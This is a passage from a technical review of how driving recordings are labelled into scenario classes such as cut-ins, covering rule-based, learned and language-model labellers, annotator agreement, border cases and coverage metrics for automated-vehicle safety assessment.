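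The definition also required a car to reach the middle part of its new lane, to exclude cars that only touch the line and return. But the sensors did not provide the position of other cars within their lanes, so the developers counted the second before and the second after each change of leader as the lane change. As a result, the program accepted abandoned lane changes as real ones. For the cut-in in the table, this rule gives a label from 2.0 to 4.0 s, a third shorter than the label from the tag rules. Reichenbächer and colleagues checked their program against video of straight motorway sections but published no detection rates.

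Ramdhan and colleagues write each class as a formula in *temporal logic*, a formal language for the order of events. Their formula for a cut-in from the right requires another car to drive in the right-hand lane until it is partly in front of the ego vehicle, then stay partly in front until it is directly in front and close. They tested the formula on 850 recordings containing 64 such cut-ins and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.327 with camera data alone, 0.813 with positions and speeds from the data set's annotations added, and 0.855 with a detailed map added as well.

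The improvement shows how much rules depend on good tracks, but the final score overstates how accurate the labels are. The reference labels came from applying the same definition to the same annotations, and people checked only a sample of them. The score therefore measures how well two versions of one rule agree, and an error in the definition would not lower it.

A trained classifier learns to recognise scenarios from labelled examples, without written definitions. For *Graph Convolutional Networks for Complex Traffic Scenario Classification* (2023), Hoek, Caesar and colleagues inspected the front-camera videos of two public data sets and labelled every frame of the selected recordings with one of eight classes, including "no scenario". Their network turns each frame into a graph of road users and points along the lane centres, each with a position, heading and speed, and learns which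 relations between them matter. It then combines neighbouring frames, including later ones, so it works only on recordings.

The network labelled 48.2% of cut-in frames correctly, while an older network that Hoek and colleagues adapted for comparison reached 58.6%. Their data contained only 77 cut-ins, compared with 175 drives straight across a junction, and cut-ins are harder to label because they involve relations between vehicles. These percentages refer to frames, so they are not comparable with the 92% reported by de Gelder and colleagues, who counted whole events. A labeller can find every cut-in and still mislabel many frames by starting each label too late.

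Hoek and colleagues sort such errors by type. A label may extend beyond the true event or cover only part of it. The network may also merge two events, split one, report one that did not happen or miss one. The researchers consider errors at the edges of an event unavoidable, since even human annotators disagree about when a cut-in begins. They found more serious errors in fewer than 30% of frames. But they had removed most of the uneventful driving from their data, so the results do not show how many false cut-ins the network would report in an ordinary hour on the motorway.

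### Language and vision-language models

Chat2Scenario (2024) was an early attempt to let engineers search recordings in plain language. The user describes a scenario, and a version of GPT-4 translates the description into fixed tags for each vehicle's activities and its positions at the start and end. Conventional rules then search the drone tracks for matches. On the hand-labelled recording, the tool found 248 of the 287 cut-ins (86.4% recall) and raised 23 false alarms (91.5% precision). *Why Braking?* (2025) criticises Chat2Scenario and similar tools for using language models mainly as translators and not to examine the traffic itself.

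In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) wrote 28 basic functions, such as "changing lanes" and "accelerating", and had a language model combine them into a program for each query. They also built a test set of 10,000 queries on 1,000 Argoverse 2 recordings. Their main measure, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds the right road user, tracks it correctly and gets the times right.

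The programs scored 64.8 with the data set's own annotated tracks and 50.1 with tracks from an automatic tracker. Tracking errors therefore lowered the score by about 15 points, but the programs often found the wrong thing even with annotated tracks. An alternative that compared images of each tracked object with the text of the query scored only 17.2, lower than selecting every object of the type named in the query. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because Davidson and colleagues had generated many of the queries from the same 28 functions.

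Checks of the generated queries showed that the language model often reversed relations. When asked for bicycles in front of a car, it might write code to find cars in front of a bicycle. In a search for cut-ins, this mistake would return cars that move in behind the ego vehicle instead of ahead of it.

A public competition in 2026 used the same queries. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, started from programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 22.1 on the validation data, and improved them in four steps:

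| Step | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Repairing broken tracks | 24.0 |
| Basic functions that tolerate noise, plus a vision-language model for details such as traffic lights | 31.5 |
| Running each program on real recordings and letting the language model correct it | 34.0 |
| Rewording the queries without changing their meaning | 35.0 |

On the test data, their system scored 36.4 and came third, behind a winning score of 38.5. Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, had one coding agent write the programs and another review them. A vision-language model then checked the images and deleted the whole result for a recording if it did not find the described event. This removes false alarms, but also real events that the model fails to recognise. Their system scored 27.9, slightly above the 26.3 of the method from *RefAV*. That method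 scored 50.1 in the original evaluation, so scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

Cao and colleagues had the best result on a second measure, timestamp balanced accuracy, at 77.2. This measure averages the share of event moments that the system finds and the share of other moments that it correctly leaves out, so guessing gives 50. A score of 77 is good for a search tool but too low for estimating exposure. In the earlier example, cut-ins happen 0.5 times per hour. If each lasts four seconds, a labeller that is right 77% of the time on both kinds of moment would mark about 1.5 seconds of real cut-ins per hour and nearly 14 minutes of other driving. A specialised labeller should do better, because many of the competition's queries are harder than a plain cut-in, but for rare classes false alarms can far outnumber real events even when the false-alarm rate is low.

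Vision-language models can also select recordings directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch 30-second clips from a test fleet, assign each to a type of unusual situation and rate its difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them, a figure that resembles precision. Huang and colleagues give no matching figure for the clips rated below 5, so the number of unusual situations the model missed is unknown.

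These models are most convincing when they tag things that tracks do not contain. Ramdhan and colleagues used a small Gemini model to identify the weather from a single image and measured an F1 score of 0.94 against human annotations. The same model recognised the extended stop sign in all seven videos of a stopped school bus, but it also falsely reported an extended stop sign in seven other recordings. For a cut-in, a team can detect the manoeuvre with rules and use the model only to tag spray, roadworks or an unusual load.

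### Shared vocabularies

Teams need shared tags to combine their labels, and two standards provide them. ISO 34504 (ISO, 2024) defines tags for describing scenarios for automated driving systems at SAE level 3 and above, which perform the whole driving task under at least some conditions. The final draft (ISO, 2023) groups the tags by what they describe: moving road users and objects, the scenery, environmental conditions, the assignment of the scenario, and its intended use in tests. Teams can extend the tags and the trees that organise them.

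OpenLABEL comes from ASAM, an industry association that develops standards for vehicle development and testing. OpenLABEL specifies a file format for sensor data labels and scenario tags, along with a standard set of tags (ASAM, 2021). A label can describe an object at one moment or, as ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains, actions and relations between objects over time. A team could therefore use one file to store the car from the table, its lane change and its position relative to the ego vehicle, and another team's software could read that file.

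Two labelling methods can use the same word but measure different things. The tag rules and the state machine both use "lane change", but their labels for the same cut-in differ by a second. Teams that exchange labels therefore need to exchange their detection rules too. Some tags are also difficult to define numerically. De Gelder and Op den Camp wanted to describe light by its measured intensity, but the intensity under street lights at a single junction varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so they used the time of day and the presence of artificial light instead.

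### What to store with each label

A bare entry such as "cut-in, 1.5 to 4.5 s" gives a reviewer no way to find out why the software assigned it. A fuller record for the same event might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Source data | Recording 0412, raw sensor files, calibration of 3 May |
| Processing | Tracker version 3.1, track 87, map version 12 |
| Class definition | "Cut-in", catalogue version 2.4 |
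| Rule version | Tag rules 1.7, with all thresholds |
| Tags | Changing lane right, 1.5–4.5 s; leader from 3.0 s; rain |
| Labeller | Software for the manoeuvre, vision-language model for the rain |
| Confidence | No score for the manoeuvre; 0.88 for the rain |
| Review | Annotator B confirmed the class and moved the start to 1.3 s |

The source data matter most. Without them, a reviewer can check whether the software applied its rules correctly to the tracks, but not whether the tracks were right. The processing versions let a team find every label that a faulty tracker may have affected. The rule version and thresholds let the team relabel old recordings after changing a definition, so that it does not mistake a change in the rules for a change in traffic.

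The labeller field should name the person or the exact model. If a language model wrote the search program, the record should include the program, because the same request can produce different code the next time, as Ramdhan and colleagues point out. A classifier's confidence score of 0.88 may not mean an 88% chance that the label is right. A rule gives no probability, but the software can store how close each measurement came to the rule's threshold. The record should keep the original label after a correction, because corrections are evidence of how often the labeller is wrong.

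OpenLABEL can record some of this. ASCS's *openlabel Properties* lists administrative tags in a separate branch of the tag hierarchy from tags for road users' behaviour.

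## Deciding the border cases

Some labels stay doubtful even when the sensor data are good, because the event lies at the edge of its class. A *border case* is a recorded scenario so close to that edge that a small change in measurement or wording gives it a different label. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes sorting recorded scenarios into types as "usually easy". That is probably true of most driving, but small changes can turn the cut-in from the earlier sections into a border case.

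### One cut-in under two definitions

The tag rules of de Gelder and colleagues require the other car to change lane and become the lead vehicle, but not to stay there for any minimum time. Demetriou and colleagues (2020), who worked with data from Volvo Cars, note in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* that a cut-in has many definitions. Theirs requires a vehicle to approach from the left lane, overtake the ego vehicle by moving into its lane, and stay in front for at least two seconds. They state no maximum distance.

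In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the other car moves in from the left, ending up 12 m ahead. The table changes one detail at a time.

| Change to the example | Tag rules | Two-second definition |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the car stays ahead | Cut-in | Cut-in |
| A wheel touches the lane line and the car returns | No cut-in | No cut-in |
| The car's centre gets 10 cm past the line, then the car returns | Cut-in | No cut-in |
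| The car moves in 90 m ahead | Depends on the time-gap limit | Cut-in |
| The car moves on into the right-hand lane after 1.5 s | Cut-in | No cut-in |
| The car comes from the right-hand lane | Cut-in | No cut-in |

The tag rules detect a lane change when the other car's measured position crosses the line. If that position is the car's centre, a car 1.8 m wide can touch the line with its wheels while its centre is still about 0.9 m outside, and the software detects no lane change. If the centre gets 10 cm past the line, the software detects a crossing and the car briefly becomes the leader. An error of 10 cm in the measured line position could therefore create or remove this cut-in. The rules also record no end to this lane change, because the car must be more than 0.35 m inside the lane for the change to count as finished.

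Whether the car 90 m ahead counts as the leader, making the event a cut-in, depends on the limit set for the time gap, which is the distance divided by the ego vehicle's speed. The gap here is 3.6 seconds, so the event is a cut-in with a limit of 4 seconds but not with a limit of 3 seconds. De Gelder and colleagues leave this limit out of their list of parameter values, so anyone reproducing their labels would have to guess it. The label also depends on the ego vehicle's speed, since at 36 m/s the same 90 m is a gap of 2.5 seconds, which is within both limits.

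The two-second definition excludes the car that leaves after 1.5 seconds, which is the most troublesome case because the ego vehicle spends that time less than half a second behind it. It is also unclear when the two seconds begin. If the car's centre is over the line for 2.2 seconds but the whole car is in the lane for only 1.5, two programmers could implement the same definition and label the case differently.

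### How much a threshold changes

Other papers define a cut-in differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) sets eight conditions, including that the car enters the lane within 25 m of the ego vehicle and ends up within 1.5 m of the lane centre. This definition excludes the car 90 m ahead and includes the one that leaves after 1.5 seconds, provided it gets far enough into the lane. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) studies drivers competing for a gap, so it counts only moves into a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds between the ego vehicle and the next car ahead. Under this definition, even the original example is not a cut-in if the road ahead of the ego vehicle is empty.

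The choice of limit can change the counts a great deal. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) applied five distance limits to 3,787 recorded lane changes, counting a lane change as a cut-in if it ended within the limit in front of the following vehicle. The five limits gave 458, 760, 991, 1,219 and 1,395 cut-ins, or from 12% to 37% of the lane changes. Exposure calculated from these counts would therefore vary by a factor of three for the same traffic.

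Some uses of labels are less sensitive to the choice of threshold. *DriveDNA* (2026) labels driving habits, such as hard braking and close following, to tell drivers apart. Moving its thresholds changed the labels near the boundary but not the study's conclusions. A team that labels with rules can easily check whether its own conclusions hold by repeating its analysis with several thresholds.

A threshold can also give the same label to events that people would distinguish. NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, gives each scene a navigation command of left, straight or right. The command is "left" or "right" if a point 20 m ahead on the planned route lies at least 2 m to that side. A lane change or a bend can meet this condition. By the formula for bends in the previous section, the sideways offset at 20 m is 2.2 m for a radius of 90 m and 1.8 m for a radius of 110 m, so the tighter bend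 counts as a turn and the other as straight ahead.

In *PlanContext*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from NAVSIM scenes and had three reviewers inspect 500 of its test cases. The reviewers found that only some lane changes had a left or right command. The 23 driving models in the study changed lane correctly on command just 0.45% of the time on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous commands may be part of the reason, since the models could not learn from them what "left" meant. A scenario class defined by a single threshold could have the same fault, although NAVSIM's commands are instructions to a driving model rather than scenario classes.

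### How often people disagree

A fixed threshold at least gives the same answer every time, whereas human annotators may disagree. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, measured labelling agreement on ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 clips in which a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system. Rules and human reviewers sorted the clips into five groups: staying in lane or following, turning, changing lane, stopping for a traffic signal or sign, and "atypical". Members of the team then relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 79.4% of them.

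Some agreement occurs by chance. If two annotators each label 90% of clips "no cut-in" and pick the clips at random, they still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

*X-Blocks* (2026) applies this formula to labels of driving contexts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and Zhou report a kappa of 0.53, and solving for the chance agreement gives

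p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.794 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.56.

Chance alone would therefore produce about 56% agreement, and the annotators achieved just over half of the possible improvement on that.

This figure is higher than the full data set would suggest, since two annotators using the five groups in its proportions would agree by chance on only about 27% of clips. The check probably used a more uneven mix of clips or a simpler question, such as whether to keep a clip for the main analysis. Wang and Zhou give no breakdown, so the result does not show which groups people confused. They also did not record who reviewed which clips, and some may have gone back to the person who first labelled them.

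ADAS-TO is a collection of driver takeovers, not a test catalogue, and none of its five groups is for cut-ins by other cars, so the 79.4% figure doesn't estimate the error rate for cut-ins. It does show that people with video and vehicle signals can disagree on about one clip in five, even when the groups are as simple as turning and changing lanes.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better agreement for a dataset of 2,050 driving events from Brisbane. Each event can have several context labels, chosen from 32 detailed labels in six broad groups. Two annotators independently labelled 303 events and chose exactly the same detailed labels for 82.2% of them and the same broad groups for 85.8%, so merging the 32 labels into six groups removed only a small part of the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit when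 two sets of labels overlap, was 0.852 for the detailed labels and 0.861 for the broad groups.

The same project shows how one person's reading of a guideline can affect a whole data set. Three annotators used the same written guide to judge whether drivers' explanations of their actions looked ahead to what might happen next. One found this in 13.2% of the explanations, the others in 71.9% and 59.7%. A version of kappa for three annotators was 0.203, while kappa for the two who mostly agreed was 0.690. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues left out the votes of the annotator with the low figure when settling this label. But about 85% of the events had only one annotator. If that had been the person with the unusual reading, the labels would have looked consistent and nobody would have noticed the problem.

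Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one answer is very common. Two of the annotators agreed 95.7% of the time on whether an explanation showed understanding of the situation, but kappa was only 0.304 because both nearly always said yes. Labelling cut-ins would have the same effect, because they are rare in ordinary driving and annotators would nearly always say no. A team should therefore report raw agreement as well as kappa.

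It should also say how it counted undecided votes. In *DriveDNA*, a person checked 240 labels and could answer "unsure". They judged 93.0% of the labels correct when "unsure" votes were excluded, but only 88% of all 240. The label for keeping a large distance, which is described there as the most subjective, had the lowest agreement, at 84%, and received five of the 12 "unsure" votes.

### Why the edges matter for safety

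Software testers often assume that failures are more likely near the edges of an input range than in the middle. Hauer and colleagues apply this assumption to driving and recommend testing "extreme" scenarios within each type. If labelling errors remove such scenarios from the database, the recorded range narrows and testers lose the cases they need most.

In an invented example, a database contains 200 cut-ins with gaps of 5 to 80 m. In 20 of them, including every one with a gap below 10 m, the other car crosses the ego vehicle's lane to reach an exit and leaves the lane within two seconds. The two-second definition excludes these 20, so the range from which engineers draw tests starts at 10 m instead of 5 m.

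Suppose the crossing car is 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, which takes half a second to react and closes 2.5 m in that time. To match the car's speed before touching it, the ego vehicle then needs a constant deceleration of Δv²/(2d), where Δv is the speed difference and d the remaining distance. From a gap of 10 m this is 25 / (2 × 7.5) ≈ 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking. From 5 m it is 25 / (2 × 2.5) = 5 m/s², three times as much. Without braking, the ego vehicle would hit the car after one second, too soon for the car's early departure to help, so the changed definition has removed the hardest tests.

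This argument does not apply to every border case, because a border case can also be easier than a typical scenario in its class. The car that moves in 90 m ahead hardly affects the ego vehicle, so leaving it out makes the remaining cut-ins harder on average.

A neighbouring class may also cover the case. Software that does not label the car 90 m ahead as a cut-in will probably label it as following or approaching. Tests for those classes can easily include a car at 90 m, so the missing cut-in label matters little. The French ministry's list has an entry for a car cutting across several lanes, which fits the car crossing to an exit. A team using that list would still test the case if the labeller assigned it to that entry and the test range included small gaps. In a catalogue with only driving freely, following, cut-in and lane change by the ego vehicle, the event would be labelled "following".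 Tests for following vary the gap and the leader's speed, so they would not include a car entering from the side.

Cases where a car touches the line and returns also tend to be labelled "following" or "driving freely". The car's drift causes no collision by itself, but a self-driving vehicle that brakes hard in response might cause one if a lorry is close behind. Tests for driving freely would not reveal this risk, because they contain no car drifting towards the line.

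The recorded range limits the tests only if engineers test nothing outside it. A team that always tests gaps of 5 m, whether or not its database contains any, keeps the hard cases in its tests, but its exposure figures will still be wrong.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table applies seven remedies to the car that leaves after 1.5 seconds.

| Remedy | What happens to this event | Main cost |
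|---|---|---|
| Written tie-break rule | It always gets the same label, for example "cut-in" if the time gap was under one second | The label may be consistently wrong |
| Second annotator | The disagreement becomes visible and someone settles it | Up to twice the work, plus the time to settle disputes |
| Several labels | It counts as a cut-in and as a crossing | Class totals add up to more than the number of events |
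| Graded label | The record says "0.5 s short of the required stay" | Someone must still choose a cut-off before counting |
| "Atypical" class | It waits for review | The class supplies no tests |
| Testing both sides | Engineers test stays of 1.5 s and 2.5 s | More tests, and exposure remains uncertain |
| Discarding | It disappears from the data | The evidence loses a hard case |

A tie-break rule is the easiest way to decide border cases. Li and colleagues check their classes in a fixed order, so a scene that fits two classes always gets the same label. For test selection, it makes sense to check the more demanding class first. But that order would inflate the class's measured exposure, so a team may need one rule for choosing tests and another for counting how often each class occurs.

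A second annotator can reveal that a definition is unclear, which no fixed rule can do. To save work, Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues used additional annotators for only about 15% of their events. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) instead uses rules and clustering to label the clear examples of driving style, and four experts label only the ambiguous ones. This puts the experts' effort where it is most useful, but they never see an event that the software has wrongly treated as clear.

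Annotators still disagree when several labels are allowed, because they must decide which ones to include. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three reviewers to list every acceptable driving action, such as "slow down and keep lane", for each of 1,768 images. All three gave identical lists for 78.5% of the images, and the team settled the other 380 or so action by action. These labels describe what a vehicle should do rather than what kind of scenario it is in, but annotators choosing several scenario classes would face the same problem.

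Graded labels preserve information that a yes-or-no label loses. Demetriou and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the paths of cars that cut in, and scored each path by its reconstruction error. In most of the unusual paths among 2,000 cut-ins, the other car slowed down after moving in, which makes them valuable for testing. But most of the unusual paths also contained sudden jumps in the measured distance, which may come from abrupt driving or from the sensor switching to a different side of the car. A reviewer can therefore use a high score to find paths to check, but not to determine whether the driving or the measurement was odd. The researchers call the score a probability, but it depends on the largest error in the set, so adding one very strange path would lower the scores of all the others. Storing how far each scenario is from each threshold, such as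 "0.5 s short", is simpler and easier to interpret.

ADAS-TO's "atypical" group is for clips with unusual scenes, complicated roads, faulty data or too little evidence. It contains 254 clips (1.5% of the total), but labels differed for about 20% of the clips in the relabelling check. Unless the checked clips were unusually difficult, most of the doubtful clips must be in the ordinary groups. People may not notice that a clip is doubtful until someone else labels it differently.

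Testing both sides of a boundary makes the exact label less important, since the vehicle has to handle the event either way. Testing every combination of sides takes eight tests for three boundaries, such as sideways movement, distance and length of stay, and 1,024 tests for ten. Testing one boundary at a time takes only 20 tests for ten boundaries but can miss failures that occur when several values are extreme together.

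Discarding ambiguous clips is common in data sets for training and comparing models. Huang and colleagues exclude cases that their experts cannot resolve. Li and colleagues have one class for scenes where the vehicle can reach an alternative route within 2 seconds and should take it, and another for scenes where it needs at least 4.5 seconds and should wait. They remove scenes that fall in between. Together with other checks, such as for unreliable map data, this reduced 12,242 candidates to 9,561. Reviewers who inspected 500 of the remaining cases disagreed with the assigned class in only three, partly because 22% of the candidates had already been removed.

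Removing ambiguous clips is reasonable for a benchmark, because a model's score means little if the right answer is unclear. But a self-driving vehicle will still meet ambiguous situations on the road, so a safety argument cannot leave them out. A team that removes such clips from its labelled classes should keep the recordings, report how many it removed and why, and draw some of its tests from them.

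## Measuring how much the catalogue covers

A team that has labelled recordings and a rule for the border cases can calculate how much its scenarios cover. Counting kilometres or scenarios does not measure coverage, because neither count has an upper limit. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts coverage metrics by two requirements from earlier research on robots: the metric should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice.

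The percentage can refer to how much of the ODD's relevant aspects the collected scenarios cover, or to how much of the relevant content in the driving data they cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) treats these as separate questions. A team that records only on dry days may label every second of its recordings and still have no scenarios for the rain in its ODD. Another team may have cut-ins in all kinds of weather but no labels for the lorries driving close behind in its recordings.

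### Four formulas on one cut-in

Tag-based coverage answers the question about the ODD. The team chooses tags that describe its ODD and counts N(L, C), the number of scenarios of class C with tag L. It also chooses n, the number of scenarios it wants for each pair of tag and class. Then

tag-based coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of classes),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The minimum stops a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. Here is an invented database with two classes and three tags:

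| Tag | Cut-in | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | 30 |
| Dark | 0 | 12 |
| Lorry behind | 2 | 25 |

For n = 1, five of the six pairs have enough scenarios, so coverage is 83%. For n = 10, it is (4 + 0 + 2 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 60 = 60%.

The other three metrics compare the labels with the recordings. If M(t) is the number of labelled scenarios in progress at instant t,

time-based coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of instants).

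With n = 1, this is the share of instants that have at least one label. A higher n also takes into account scenarios that happen in parallel.

For actor-based coverage, the team first defines which road users are relevant, for example everyone who comes within 50 m of the ego vehicle. If A is the set of relevant road users and B the set of those who take part in at least one labelled scenario,

actor-based coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

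A car may be close to the ego vehicle for a minute and take part in a scenario for only two seconds of it. Actor-over-time coverage takes this into account:

actor-over-time coverage = (1/|A|) Σₐ (1/|Tₐ|) Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)).

Here Tₐ is the set of instants at which road user a is relevant, the inner sum runs over those instants, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that involve a at instant t.

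Suppose a ten-second recording, sampled at one instant per second, contains the cut-in from the earlier sections. A lorry stays 15 m behind the ego vehicle throughout, and the catalogue has only two classes, "cut-in" and "following".

| Seconds | What happens | Label | Car in a scenario? | Lorry in a scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The car overtakes on the left | None | No | No |
| 4–6 | The car moves in | Cut-in | Yes | No |
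| 7–10 | The ego vehicle follows the car | Following | Yes | No |

Time-based coverage is 70%. Actor-based coverage is 50%, because the lorry belongs to no scenario. Actor-over-time coverage is (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 35%.

### The highD experiment

De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on highD, a data set of cars and trucks filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle once and assumed it could see everything within 100 m. They ended each recording 100 m before the ego vehicle's final position, because vehicles ahead of it would otherwise disappear from the drone's view. This produced 109,986 small data sets, in which their software found 237,497 scenarios in ten classes.

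| Class | Scenarios | Count for the rarest tag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle cruising | 102,308 | 4,154 |
| Leading vehicle accelerating | 22,296 | 1,127 |
| Leading vehicle decelerating | 20,351 | 982 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 5,052 | 201 |
| Cut-in ahead of the ego vehicle | 2,992 | 161 |
| Cut-out (the leading vehicle leaves the lane) | 3,069 | 95 |
| Ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 | 12 |
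| Ego vehicle merges between two vehicles | 819 | 13 |
| Ego vehicle overtakes | 38,147 | 870 |
| Another vehicle overtakes | 40,307 | 1,151 |

Some of these events overlap. For example, the same lane change can be a cut-in for the car behind and a merge for the car that moves.

There were 18 tags: two for vehicle type, eight for starting position, two for large speed differences and six for activities such as braking or changing lane. Every tag occurred at least 12 times in every class, so tag-based coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, the published counts give 96.6%, with the shortfall entirely in the cut-outs and the two classes where the ego vehicle changes lane. None of the tags describes weather, light or road layout, so the 100% is no evidence that the database has cut-ins in rain. De Gelder and colleagues suggest calculating the metric separately for such groups of tags.

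Time-based coverage was about 75%. At the other instants, either no other vehicle was present or none fitted any of the ten classes. Adding an eleventh class, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100%.

That increase comes mostly from how the classes are defined. Three of the original classes already describe a leading vehicle that cruises, accelerates or decelerates, so adding a class for having no leading vehicle leaves almost no moment uncovered. In the ten-second example, the same addition would raise time-based coverage from 70% to 100%. The two actor metrics would stay at 50% and 35% because the new class involves no other road user, and the lorry would still be missing. In a more extreme case from De Gelder and colleagues, a catalogue with only "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" also reaches 100% time-based coverage. False labels can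 also raise the figure. Time-based coverage is therefore more useful for finding unlabelled stretches to inspect than as a score.

For the actor metrics, the researchers counted only main actors, the road users without which a scenario could not occur. They drew a box around each ego vehicle and varied the box's size. When the box covered only the same lane up to 10 m ahead, actor-based coverage was 100%. At 15 m it was lower, because in a traffic jam the box also included the car in front of the leading vehicle, and that car was not a main actor. Coverage fell substantially when the box included the next lane, where most vehicles are main actors only during overtaking. It fell further when the box included vehicles two lanes away, which no scenario class involves, and when it included vehicles behind the ego vehicle. Actor-over-time coverage followed the same pattern and was generally a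 little lower.

These lower figures better show what the ten classes leave out, but they depend on who counts as a participant. Counting everyone present in a scenario, instead of only the main actors, would have made actor-based coverage practically the same as time-based coverage.

Scoring well on both questions is hard. Adding rare classes helps a catalogue account for everything in the recordings, but each new class also needs scenarios with every tag, so tag-based coverage tends to fall. Some pairs of class and tag, such as cut-ins on single-lane roads, may never be filled. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what percentage is enough, and industry has no settled answer either. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies and found an important gap in determining whether test evidence is comprehensive enough.

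### Ranges and combinations

The four metrics treat a cut-in at 12 m and one at 70 m alike unless a tag separates them. To measure coverage within a class, a team can divide each parameter into intervals, or bins. *Range coverage* is the share of a parameter's bins that contain at least one test. A cell is one combination of bins from different parameters, such as a gap of 10 to 15 m at 24 to 26 m/s, and *combination coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

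The table adds parameters to the cut-in one at a time.

| Parameter added | Bins | Cells so far | Fewest tests for full range coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 5–80 m | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ego speed, 20–36 m/s | 8 | 120 | 15 |
| Duration of the lane change, 2–8 s | 6 | 720 | 15 |
| Relative speed | 5 | 3,600 | 15 |
| Weather | 4 | 14,400 | 15 |
| Side | 2 | 28,800 | 15 |
| Day or night | 2 | 57,600 | 15 |

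Fifteen tests are always enough for full range coverage, because each test fills one bin of every parameter. The 500 recorded cut-ins from the earlier example could fill at most 0.9% of the 57,600 cells. A simulator that needs 20 to 25 seconds per run could fill them all in about two weeks, but one more parameter with ten bins would extend that to about five months.

Range coverage can therefore be high even when most combinations of parameter values are untested. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used five parameters for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists: two speeds, an angle, a distance and a time of appearance. These had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins. After 1,024 simulated runs, every bin contained a test, and they reported 100% coverage of the parameter space. But the bins form 15,120 cells, of which 1,024 runs can fill at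 most 6.8%, and nine well-chosen runs would have produced the same 100%. They also reported testing 87% of the "critical" combinations, such as a high speed with little time to a collision. This figure is more informative, but it depends on which combinations they counted as critical. De Gelder and colleagues note in their 2025 review that an earlier metric for ODD coverage also considers parameters one at a time.

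A compromise is to cover every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, instead of for all of them at once. *ComOpT* (2021) illustrates this with weather, manoeuvre and road shape. After a first test with sun, driving straight ahead and a straight road, its algorithm chooses rain, a U-turn and a T-junction, because that test covers three new pairs. For the cut-in with seven parameters, covering all pairs takes at least 15 × 8 = 120 tests, far fewer than 57,600. Covering only pairs may miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a 12 m gap, heavy spray and darkness. Pairwise coverage is one criterion for choosing among the many combinations, although *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that no such criteria exist. However, pairwise coverage gives a harmless pair the same weight as a dangerous one.

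Aviation has a stricter standard. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one test in every cell, except cells that are provably impossible or not critical. These exceptions removed roughly 60% of the cells in its case study, an AI-based system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The method then lists every empty cell, so engineers know which tests to add. The result still depends on the size of the bins, since large bins can hide dangerous gaps and small ones require many more tests. Having a test in a cell also does not prove that the system behaves correctly throughout it. For example, a vehicle may pass a cut-in at 14 m and fail one at 11 m, though both fall into the bin from 10 to 15 m.

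*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) avoids the sharp edges of bins by letting each recorded scenario cover a small ellipsoid around its own parameter values. Coverage is the volume of all the ellipsoids together, divided by an estimate of the volume they could eventually fill. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to how the covered volume grows with more data, and the curve reaches 100% of the estimate only with infinite data.

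Coverage is harder to measure when a generative model produces the test scenarios, because the model may not produce what the engineer asked for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that yields a daytime scene with only vehicles. In the paper's main experiment, 304 of 360 requests came out fully as specified and 56 only in part, so counting requests would have overstated coverage. The paper instead measures coverage by the requested conditions that actually occurred in plausible runs, after removing duplicates and simulator errors.

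### Graph patterns and conflict types

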